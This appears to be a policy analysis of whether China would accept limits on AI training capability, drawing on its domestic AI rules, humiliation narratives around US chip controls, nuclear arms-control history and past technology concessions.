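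Regulators have also retreated from strict rules on generative AI. In April 2023 they proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and favour growth when they feel vulnerable. Leaders had reason to feel vulnerable in 2023, because ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the draft, the economy was weak, and the new American chip controls looked as though they might cripple Chinese AI.

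Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules are as strict as they look. She argues that since the crackdown Chinese regulators have mostly tried to help the AI industry grow, according to a summary on the University of Cologne blog. In the DigiChina forum she says that regulators let companies go ahead, then step in once a concrete risk emerges. That works for deepfakes, which the authorities can remove afterwards, but it would be a poor way to handle a model that could do irreversible damage the first time something went wrong.

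The domestic rules show that the party does not object in principle to restraining AI companies. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a capability limit, because they mainly cover what AI services show the public and how those services treat users. A company could comply with nearly all of the rules and still train the most powerful model in the world.

### Whether self-reliance rules out a cap

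If China and the United States agreed to cap the computing power that any developer in either country could use to train a model, China could comply using only Chinese chips and software. Nothing in Xi's speeches of 2016 and 2018 would rule out such an agreement, because his complaint in both was that foreigners controlled technology China needed. A cap would limit how much computing power developers used, regardless of who made the chips.

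The terms could change that. If Washington alone could lower the threshold, or if inspections depended on American equipment, China would be giving a foreign government the sort of control Xi has spent years trying to end. He told the Politburo to "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance", so the objection would apply to the rules as well as the chips. A cap that China accepted in return for better American chips might also fit the doctrine worse than the same cap alone, because China would deepen its dependence as well as limit itself.

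The party's ambition to catch up is a more serious obstacle. Xi wants superiority in AI, and planners want larger computing clusters. Officials could reasonably ask how China would win if it agreed to stop while the United States was ahead. They would find a high threshold that neither country expected to reach soon much easier to defend than one that froze the present gap. They would be objecting to losing the competition, and Beijing might object even if China already made every chip it needed. Sheehan (2024) similarly concluded in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Beijing had made safety in general a higher priority, but that its concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

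Smaller concessions fit existing policy quite well. Officials could present an incident channel as part of the early-warning and emergency systems that Xi requested. Exchanges of testing methods would resemble the security assessments in the plan. On human control, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". Foreign inspection would be much harder to justify, because it is difficult to call a system autonomously controllable while American inspectors examine it.

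Even the case for slowing down can be published in China. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview, under the headline "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should be the top priority. The interviewer was a commentator for the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, so the interview shows that the argument was permitted more than that it was endorsed.

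### Public wording and private bargaining

Party texts are most reliable as evidence of what Xi wants officials to work on and what they can safely say. A diplomat who proposes an early-warning system for AI can quote Xi in support, but one who proposes a cap on AI training would be taking a personal risk unless Xi had already approved the idea, because no such quote exists. This probably makes Chinese negotiators more cautious than their leaders need to be.

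It is much harder to tell from the same texts what Xi would accept in private. The party held back his May 2018 speech for nearly three years, and a leader willing to trade a capability limit for something valuable would have good reason not to announce it, since he would get worse terms.

If Xi decided to accept a cap, the existing wording of party documents would not be much of an obstacle. Officials could describe the cap as coordinating development with security, and point out that China had written the rules as an equal and would go on making its own chips. Some might privately find this description strained, but only Xi has the authority to say what self-reliance requires.

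## How officials and media present US technology controls as humiliation

Xi can decide what self-reliance requires, but he has less control over what people associate with American demands. Chinese children learn at school that foreign powers dictated terms to China for a century because it was weak. When officials or journalists describe US chip controls as the latest case of this, they make it harder to present any limit Washington wants, even a useful one, as an ordinary agreement.

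### The century of humiliation in history and at school

Britain won the first Opium War of 1839–42 with steam-powered gunboats that Chinese war junks could not match, and took Hong Kong Island. Under later treaties, foreign powers limited the tariffs China could charge, tried their own citizens on Chinese soil and supplied the senior staff of the Chinese customs service. Japan took Taiwan in 1895. In 1900 eight countries, including the United States, sent troops against the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, and occupied Beijing. The 1901 settlement, the Boxer Protocol, imposed a huge indemnity on China and banned it from importing weapons, or the materials to make them, for two years. This ban is probably the period's closest equivalent to a modern export control. Japan's invasion, which began in 1931, killed many millions of people.

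The Communist Party has not always dwelt on these defeats. Under Mao, it celebrated its own victories and blamed China's weakness mainly on corrupt Chinese rulers, according to *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (Wang, 2008). William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese nationalism whom Wang cites, found no new books about "national humiliation" in the National Library of China's records for 1947 to 1990.

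That changed after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Days later, Deng Xiaoping told army commanders that the party's biggest mistake in ten years had been in education, because it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". The party began a patriotic education campaign in 1991 and expanded it greatly in 1994. Older textbooks had blamed China's suffering on class enemies at home, but new ones blamed foreign powers. From 1992 even students applying to study science or engineering had to learn modern Chinese history for the university entrance exam, so most Chinese engineers under about fifty have studied it.

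The party also chose 100 museums, battlefields and monuments as model sites for patriotic education. Forty commemorate conflicts with foreigners, and half of those concern the war against Japan. Seven are about the Opium Wars and four are about the Korean War, in which China fought the United States. Judging by these sites, Americans are fairly minor antagonists in the story of national humiliation, so a commentator who applies that story to chip controls has to stretch it.

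Wang developed his argument in a book, *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012). As he recalls in Wilson Quarterly's *The Past's Transformative Power*, he wanted to explain how the party survived 1989, and why young people who had demanded democracy in the 1980s were soon protesting against the West. He gives the campaign much of the credit, but it drew on feelings people already had. The book's title is a slogan that became popular around 1915, according to Fredman's review, *Chinese Exceptionalism*, and many people heard about the invasions from their parents and grandparents. Wang says in the 2008 article that he does not try to measure how much the campaign increased nationalism. Rising incomes in the same years might have made people prouder of China even without the campaign.

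Callahan's *China: The Pessoptimist Nation* gives pride as much weight as humiliation. It argues that Chinese foreign policy centers on an "identity dilemma", in which positive and negative feelings about China's place in the world reinforce each other, rather than a security dilemma, in which countries arm because they fear one another. If this is right, Beijing probably cares a good deal about whether an AI agreement treats China as an equal, perhaps more than military risk alone would suggest.

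### What the story teaches about technology

The popular slogan "backwardness incurs beatings" (*luohou jiu yao aida*) applies the story to technology. It means that foreigners attacked China because it had fallen behind. Wang notes that the party has used the slogan to justify new weapons, the nuclear programme and manned space flight.

The episode most like a chip ban is the withdrawal of technical aid by the Soviet Union, then a communist ally, after the century of humiliation had officially ended. In June 1959 the Soviets went back on a promise to give China a prototype atomic bomb. The following summer they withdrew more than a thousand technical experts, leaving many projects unfinished. Chinese scientists code-named their own bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in October 1964. This episode is a better argument for self-reliance than the Opium Wars, because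 China lost access to foreign technology and managed without it.

Someone thinking of the unequal treaties would object to an AI agreement that bound only China or gave foreigners authority on Chinese soil. A person more concerned with China's past backwardness would object even to an identical cap on both countries if it kept China behind.

### How self-criticism became an accusation

In April 2018, three days after Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, began a series on technologies that China could not make well enough for itself. By 3 July it had covered 35. The Chinese term for these is *kabozi*, "stuck by the neck", usually translated as "chokepoint". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the series in *Chokepoints* (2022) and considered it unusually frank. Chinese officials often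 complain in policy documents that "others" control key technologies, but they rarely specify which technologies or who the others are.

The foreign suppliers named in the articles were often not American. CSET's *Appendix*, which summarises all 35 articles, lists Dutch and Japanese companies as the leading makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits on chips. An engineer at the Dutch company, ASML, reportedly told the head of a Chinese competitor that he could not copy its machines even with the blueprints. Makers of high-end phone screens depended on Canon Tokki, a Japanese company that built at most about a dozen of its best machines a year. The reporter wrote that it "holds the industry by the throat" because of its experience, patents and small output, not because of any foreign government.

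Much of the blame fell on China itself. Chinese companies preferred foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and inventions from Chinese universities often failed to reach the market. Many colleges had closed their welding programmes. China mined the best indium and tin for display coatings and exported them to Japan, while its display makers bought imported coating materials because that "saves trouble". On chips, the computer scientist Li Guojie warned that "you can't close the gap just by throwing money at it".

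An expert on chip-design software thought a short American ban would do China little good, because Chinese engineers would use pirated copies and wait for it to end. The expert thought a ban lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". This was a technical judgement about incentives and did not appeal to national honour.

One of the 35 chokepoints was the airworthiness standards for aircraft engines. American and European regulators have refined their standards over decades with many engines in service, and they accept each other's approvals. China wrote a similar standard in 2009 but had designed too few engines of its own to win the same recognition. Chinese AI developers could see safety tests as another chokepoint if American companies and officials wrote the tests and decided whose models passed.

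The newspaper's editor, Liu Yadong, thought boasting had made the problem worse. On 21 June 2018 he told a seminar in Beijing that people who exaggerated China's achievements had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", according to South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*. Xinhua had recently hailed high-speed rail, electronic payments, bike sharing and online shopping as China's "four new great inventions", although none originated there. The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018) reports that Liu also blamed such talk for encouraging foreigners to see China as a threat. In a later speech, covered in South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth*, he called a lack of scientific spirit the most fundamental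 cause of China's weakness in research.

Official media took a similar line to Liu. Hu Xijin, who edited the nationalist Global Times, wrote that such voices helped Chinese society "keep a clear head", and the People's Daily ran similar commentaries. Pang Zhongying, a foreign affairs specialist in Beijing, guessed in South China Morning Post's *US 'so scared' of China's progress?* that the leadership had ordered the change because its propaganda was causing a backlash abroad. If he was right, the self-criticism was also partly a response to American pressure.

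Over the next two years the emphasis moved from why China depended on foreigners to how foreigners might use that dependence. The newsletter The Asymmetric reports that after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei, Beijing set up a national technology security system and its main science funding body began an emergency project on chokepoints. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. That September he warned scientists about China's reliance on imported components, and the education ministry published a summary of the 35 articles. CSET's *35 key stranglehold technologies* is a translation of that summary.

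In March 2023, Xi told business representatives in China's political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, creating unprecedented challenges for its development. He seldom criticises the United States by name in public. The charge had some basis, since Washington had restricted exports of AI chips to all of China five months earlier. But the 2018 reporters had found many reasons for China's dependence that had nothing to do with Washington, and Xi's statement omitted them.

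The older argument persists. Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* describes a Professor Chen, an influential science policy adviser, who has written in the People's Daily about using collaborative research to develop domestic versions of chokepoint technologies. He also stresses the need for talent.

### What spokespeople and state media say about chips

Chinese spokespeople answering questions about chips in 2026 used drier language than Xi had. On 4 June He Yongqian of the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and harming Chinese companies' "legitimate rights and interests", and urged it to "correct its wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). On 12 November Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, asked about reports that a Chinese university had bought Nvidia's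 H200 chips despite the controls, objected to "discriminatory lists" and the "overstretching" of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Five days later her colleague Guo Jiakun called the November rule economic coercion and complained of long-arm jurisdiction and American interference in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua.

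None of the three mentioned history, perhaps partly because they were also talking to foreign governments. Officials in Malaysia or Brazil may not care much about the Boxer Protocol, but they do care whether Washington can require a licence for chips their companies buy. Unlike historical grievances, legal complaints also leave room for a settlement, because Washington can withdraw a rule.

Mao's and Guo's language differs from Xi's only in degree. Both accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese institutions or industries, and Xi also used the word suppression in 2023. A Chinese listener might also connect long-arm jurisdiction with the foreign courts of the treaty ports, though neither Mao nor Guo made the comparison.

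State media have been blunter on social media. In March 2021, after American and Chinese diplomats argued in front of the cameras in Alaska, the People's Daily posted a photograph of the talks on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, together with one of the signing of the Boxer Protocol in 1901. The widely shared post concerned a diplomatic quarrel rather than chips. It was as much a boast as a complaint, because it implied that China no longer had to accept humiliation like that of 1901.

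Chinese media can also present the controls as a sign of American weakness, which gives readers who believe it little reason to feel humiliated. In March 2026 a Global Times headline cited an analyst who thought Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. Another headline, about a possible American cap on H200 sales, quoted an expert who saw "rising anxiety" over the lack of buyers.

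### Whether anyone has counted the language

These examples show that Chinese officials and media use several kinds of language, but not how often they use each. Researchers do not appear to have published a count of humiliation language in Chinese coverage of technology disputes. The nearest studies measure something else:

- Xu and Zhao (2023) charted the share of People's Daily articles that mentioned the century of humiliation from 1946 to 2015. The series stops before the ZTE ban and covers every subject.
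- *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy* (2025) classified comments on videos about relations between China and the United States. About 46 percent of the Chinese comments, or 96,150, were negative towards the United States, and most of those were criticism or complaints rather than hatred. A comment can be hostile without mentioning humiliation.
- *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) examined state narratives on Chinese social media. Those about Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew on resentment of the West, while those about the Olympics relied on pride.
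- Pan, Li and Li (2026), in *Representing national images of self and others through China's diplomatic discourse*, studied foreign ministry briefings during the pandemic. Spokespeople generally praised China and criticised its opponents, but adjusted this pattern to suit China's interests.

It would be useful to compare how often terms such as "national humiliation" and "unequal treaty" appear in articles on export controls and in other articles about the United States, before and after October 2022. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake the most colourful posts for typical coverage.

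### Whether the story constrains Beijing

Some evidence suggests that the humiliation story can harden opinion. Xu and Zhao asked 1,890 urban Chinese internet users to each read one of four texts. One group read textbook passages that presented the Boxers as heroes resisting cruel foreigners, while a control group read about interior design. The textbook passages raised a measure of victim sentiment by 0.13 standard deviations, according to Wu, a Stanford researcher who reran the analysis. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Those who read the passages also became more suspicious of foreign governments and more supportive of tough policies, particularly over trade and American sanctions on Huawei.

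The effects appeared only among people without a college degree. Most of the officials and executives who would have to carry out a computing cap are graduates, so the experiment suggests that a reminder of the Boxers would not change their minds much. But they may already have absorbed the lesson at school. *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, notes that lifelong exposure to the story could make the experiment understate the story's true effect. Xu and Zhao also did not ask whether people would turn against a leader who signed an agreement.

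The party has changed its account of national humiliation more than once, which suggests that the account does not dictate policy. Yinan He's *Remembering and Forgetting the War* finds that Beijing avoided disputes with Japan over history from the 1950s to the 1970s, when it had strategic reasons to get along with Tokyo, and took them up in the early 1980s for domestic political reasons. Chang's *Recalling Victory, Recounting Greatness* (2021) shows that official accounts of the Second World War have changed again under Xi and now emphasise victory more than victimhood. In the first half of his speech on the war's 70th anniversary, Xi used the word "victory" twelve times. Unlike his predecessors on earlier anniversaries, he did not mention the Nanjing Massacre. A school textbook issued in 2017 adopted the same emphasis.

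If leaders can rewrite the story to suit their policy, the story is probably not the main cause of the policy. But they can still be stuck with beliefs that they or their predecessors encouraged. He argues that public anger can reinforce a dispute that leaders began for their own purposes. Wang makes a similar point about schools and party offices, which go on teaching an idea after the leaders who introduced it have moved on. Xi has also kept the older theme. At the party's centenary in 2021, he warned that the Chinese people would never let foreigners "bully, oppress or enslave" them.

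Beijing's actions after it uses this kind of language itself are a better test. On 29 April 2025, during a tariff war, the foreign ministry released a video, "Never Kneel Down", which warned that giving in to a bully only invites more bullying. Less than two weeks later, Chinese negotiators agreed to a truce with Washington in Geneva. Both countries cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points, so Chinese officials could describe the deal as a fair exchange.

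## Chinese arguments that limits on capability protect the leaders

Equal terms are harder to defend in an AI agreement than in a tariff truce, because one country is ahead and would stay ahead if both stopped where they are now. Beijing has complained since 1963 that arms control preserves the leader's advantage in this way. The complaint is a version of the "ladder-kicking" charge, which is that a leading country bans others from using the means by which it got ahead.

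Applied to a capability limit, the argument has four steps:

1. The leading country got ahead by developing the technology without restrictions.
2. A limit introduced now would fix the present ranking, because followers could no longer do what the leader did.
3. The leader would also have the most say over how the rule was written and who enforced it.
4. The rule would therefore be unfair, however much safety it provided.

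The second step depends on where the negotiators set the limit. The fourth step does not show that China should refuse, since a country can gain from an unfair rule if the alternative is an accident that harms everyone.

This objection is more about the terms of a deal than how the deal looks, so changing the sponsor would not resolve it. But the argument is also politically useful, because an official who dislikes an agreement for any reason can call it a trick to keep China second, even without knowing anything about AI.

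### From tariffs to technology

The ladder image comes from the German economist Friedrich List. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he complained that Britain had protected its manufacturers and shipping until no other country could compete with them, and then recommended free trade to everyone else. He compared this to someone who "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

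Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist, extended the charge to the United States and other rich countries in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged 40 to 50 percent in 1875 and 44 percent in 1913. Rich countries later used loan conditions and trade rules to press poor countries to give up similar protection. The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded and so could not show that tariffs caused their success.

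Even if Chang was right about tariffs, AI differs because a sufficiently powerful system might endanger people in every country, whoever built it. A German cotton mill threatened British profits but not British lives. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and China has a long record of objections there.

### The test ban of 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal. China carried out its first test fourteen months later, above ground.

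A month after the signing, Premier Zhou Enlai told visitors from Kenya why China opposed the treaty. He said the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they "have already gotten the essential data". He argued that they had kept everything still useful to them, including underground testing, stockpiling and the freedom to supply their allies, while non-nuclear countries that signed would give up the right to a bomb and still face nuclear blackmail. The record, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), contains nearly all of the first two steps of the modern argument.

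China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, objected to the Limited Test Ban Treaty when he met his American counterpart, John Cabot, two days after it was signed. He asked how a few nuclear powers could decide questions that affected all of humanity. He also objected to President Kennedy's description of other countries as stable or unstable, responsible or irresponsible. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Wang called the treaty a "dirty fraud".

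His suspicion had some basis. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to show that Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, would help limit or prevent China's nuclear development.

In a statement that August, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the Soviet government answered part of the complaint well by pointing out that the United States had already been free to test underground and build more weapons before the treaty. The treaty seemed to favor Washington only when compared with a complete ban. Compared with no treaty, it restricted every signatory, though a country that had not yet tested would lose the most.

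Beijing said it wanted a complete ban. On 31 July it had proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, end all tests, including underground ones, and dismantle foreign bases, and that heads of government meet to discuss the plan. The terms were formally equal, but a country with no bombs would have given up little. They also had no chance of being accepted. Cabot told Wang that disarmament was impossible without verification, and *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's own summary of the plan, does not mention inspection.

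Sinha (1964), an Indian foreign ministry official, argued in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* that the whole proposal was a tactic to build popular justification for China's own bomb. India had recently lost a border war to China, so he was hardly neutral, but he quoted a revealing remark by China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". If Beijing wanted the bomb for status and defence, a fairer treaty would not have stopped it. Zhou could have sincerely thought the test ban unfair and still have had more important reasons to reject it.

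### An unequal treaty that favoured China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 permits nuclear weapons only for countries that tested one before 1967. China had already tested one, so the treaty gave it a privileged position.

Beijing denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states suited China. Premier Zhao Ziyang called it discriminatory on a visit to Washington in 1984, although he added that China did not favour the spread of nuclear weapons. China usually complained that other countries had to renounce the bomb while the two superpowers kept building. Self-interest alone does not explain this position very well. Beijing also wanted to lead the developing world and disliked rules that Washington and Moscow had written together. It joined the treaty in 1992 and has since defended it.

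In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join talks on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Fu Cong, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, replied that the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's. Malay Mail (2020) reported that he said China would join "the next day" if Washington came down to China's level, but added that this was not going to happen. According to China Daily (2020), he also accused Washington of wanting an excuse to abandon the treaty.

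The State Department welcomed what it called China's willingness to talk. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry called the American idea a political trick (Huang, 2020, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*). Fu had therefore been refusing, and naming a condition he expected Washington to reject. As with the 1963 plan, Beijing could say it favoured equality without having to show that it would accept an equal limit.

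### What the Shenzhen meeting changed

A month before Xi met Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, China still seemed opposed to joining nuclear disarmament talks. On 16 October 2026, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that China's nuclear forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join the talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

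On 19 November the three presidents agreed to start talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This is the only new nuclear commitment in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and it doesn't limit any country's arsenal. But Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. He may have been softening the condition or just being polite as the host.

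Trump told Fox News that in the private discussion the Chinese had offered to stop building if he would "reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons". In May, the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. On those figures, the condition Fu set in 2020 would now require the United States to give up about 4,400 warheads. A cut of 2,000 would leave it with around 3,000, still five times as many as China.

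If Trump described the offer correctly, Beijing was willing to stop while well behind, provided that the leader made some reductions. This would be a large change and would suggest that Beijing's objection to ladder-kicking is negotiable. But Trump is the only source for the offer, and he had also reported a "very positive response" from Xi in May, five months before Mao Ning called Chinese participation impossible.

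Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, and that the five made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022. So Beijing has agreed to new talks with Washington and Moscow but has not publicly accepted any limit.

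China's place among the powers has also changed. In 1963 Wang complained that a few powers were settling the world's affairs among themselves, but in 2026 China hosted a meeting of three. When a journalist asked whether such meetings might weaken institutions that include everyone else, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that all countries, "big or small, are equal", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026).

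### How Chinese officials apply the argument to AI

Chinese diplomats began using similar language about AI in 2023. That July, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused some developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological progress to keep their dominance. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published that October, asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. In March 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned that fencing off AI would be a historic mistake and would weaken humanity's ability to deal with the risks.

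Fu Cong's own career also moved from nuclear weapons to AI. He became China's ambassador to the UN in 2024, and that July he criticised planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, saying they would divide the world over the rules for AI.

These officials were attacking export controls, investment bans and closed groups, all of which restrict China but not American developers. The inference that they would say the same of a cap on both countries is reasonable, partly because Americans have themselves mixed the two kinds of limit. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but American companies could have gone on training such models at home.

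Some Americans who make safety arguments also hope to keep the United States ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that effective controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, and that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Amodei warns about AI risk more than most executives do, but a Chinese reader could fairly ask whether he would want the same limits if China were ahead.

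Chinese officials also accuse Washington of using security as a pretext. Asked about an alleged Chinese spy at Nvidia, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Washington should stop inventing such stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). Because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", a Chinese audience used to hearing that American security claims are pretexts may easily think the same of American safety claims.

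But Beijing does not object to thresholds as such. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee that works with the Cyberspace Administration published an AI safety framework that recommended registering systems once their computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain level. Companies with systems above that level would have extra duties but could keep developing them, and China would set the level itself.

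### The case of the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier, and no Chinese company had anything as good.

A six-month pause at that level would have stopped OpenAI at once, while Chinese companies could have used the time to catch up. This contradicts the ladder-kicking argument, under which Chinese developers should have lost out. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed the pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China". If each side expects the same limit to help the other, at least one of them has probably misjudged whom it would restrict.

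Chinese reactions also varied. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the letter. That spring Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360, said that failing to develop such systems was the greatest insecurity. His objection was that China needed the technology, not that the rules favoured the leader, so it would apply even to a fair pause.

### Chinese scientists who want limits

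The argument also has less support among prominent Chinese scientists than its use by diplomats might suggest. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI systems. The signatories said that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. They also asked governments to require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

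In October 2025, Yao and Zhang went further and signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks.

Neither man speaks for the party, and organisers of such statements tend to approach people who are likely to agree, so the signatures do not show that Beijing would accept a cap. But it is hard to dismiss every limit as an American ploy when Chinese experts with no interest in protecting an American lead have asked for some. These experts are probably worried that a dangerous system could harm people in China, whether a Chinese or an American company built it.

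Diplomats could reply that fallout from atmospheric tests was also a shared danger, yet Beijing rejected the 1963 treaty and kept testing above ground until 1980. Leaders who think a technology is essential to their country's survival may knowingly accept a risk that their scientists would not.

### Which limits the argument defeats

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much where a limit is set. Suppose the leader's largest training run has used 100 units of computing power and the follower's 40.

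| Limit | Leader's maximum | Follower's maximum | Gap if both reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country stops where it is | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| New runs stop at 50, but existing models stay in use | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One ceiling at the leader's level | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One ceiling above both countries | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The objection is correct about the first two limits. A freeze preserves the whole lead, and a low cap on new training preserves most of it if the leader can keep what it has already built. The second limit is closest to Zhou's complaint about countries that had finished collecting their data. It is also easy to propose by accident, since few companies would agree to delete a model that customers were already using.

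A common ceiling on capability favors the follower, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait there, which lets the follower catch up. The follower therefore has more reason than the leader to sign, and American officials might be the ones who call the deal unfair.

Export controls complicate this. If they stopped the follower from assembling more than 60 units, a ceiling of 200 would let the gap grow to 140. The ceiling would apply equally to both countries in law, but China would not have the chips to reach it. Beijing could reasonably demand that Washington relax its controls as part of the bargain. However, the Soviet answer of 1963 applies here too, because the controls would cause that gap and it could grow larger without a ceiling.

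The size of a training run is also an imperfect measure of capability. A country with more chips can run more copies of the same model, and one with better researchers can get more out of the same computing power. An identical ceiling for both countries would therefore weaken the objection that limits protect the leader but not remove it, since the United States could keep some advantage.

Bans on particular dangerous acts are much less open to this objection. Catching up does not require either country to build an AI system that helps terrorists make a pathogen, so banning such systems does not change which country is ahead. The red line against systems that improve themselves is harder to classify, because the country that is behind might hope to overtake the leader through automated research and could see the ban as removing its best chance.

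Even a well-designed ceiling would face the same objection if Washington ran the verification. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would learn which chips it used and perhaps who had supplied them, and the US government could use that information to add companies to the Entity List. In a 1996 statement circulated at the United Nations, Beijing asked for a complete nuclear test ban that was "fair, reasonable and verifiable", with universal adherence. An AI ceiling with inspectors from both countries, or from an international body, would come closer to those terms, though Chinese officials would still want a guarantee that nothing the inspectors saw would reach the Commerce Department.

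## Technology restraints China accepted under US pressure

Since 1990, Beijing has accepted several restraints on technology while Washington was pressing for them. One is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. China got much of what it wanted in the treaty, including a rule that inspectors may enter a country only if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. Chinese leaders can evidently give way on technology, and the record also shows what they got in return, how they explained it at home and whether they kept their word.

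### Missile exports

In the early 1990s Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles to Pakistan and the Middle East and to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement among mostly Western exporters to restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. After American intelligence detected a Chinese M-11 training missile and launcher in Pakistan, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in June 1991 and blocked sales of satellites and powerful computers to China. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, uses documents and interviews with officials on both sides to reconstruct what followed.

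Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November. Premier Li Peng would not commit China to the MTCR, and Baker was about to leave when the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, agreed to a text. Qian had the promise changed from China "will observe" the guidelines to China "intends to observe" them. The Chinese foreign ministry then announced only that China "may consider observing" them. Washington lifted the sanctions in early 1992, after Beijing confirmed the commitment in a secret letter.

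Few Chinese readers would have known that there was anything to concede. Medeiros found that even the aerospace industry's daily newspaper had not discussed the American sanctions on aerospace companies. An agreement with Washington can also strengthen the leaders who make it. Deng Xiaoping and Qian wanted to end China's isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, while conservatives wanted to confront the West. The agreement with Baker helped Deng's side because it suggested that his approach worked.

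Restraints that China accepted under US pressure were vulnerable to later US decisions. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was behind in the polls, agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. The sale embarrassed Deng Xiaoping and gave his opponents grounds to criticize him. Two months later China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to a former CIA official. Evan Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16 sale.

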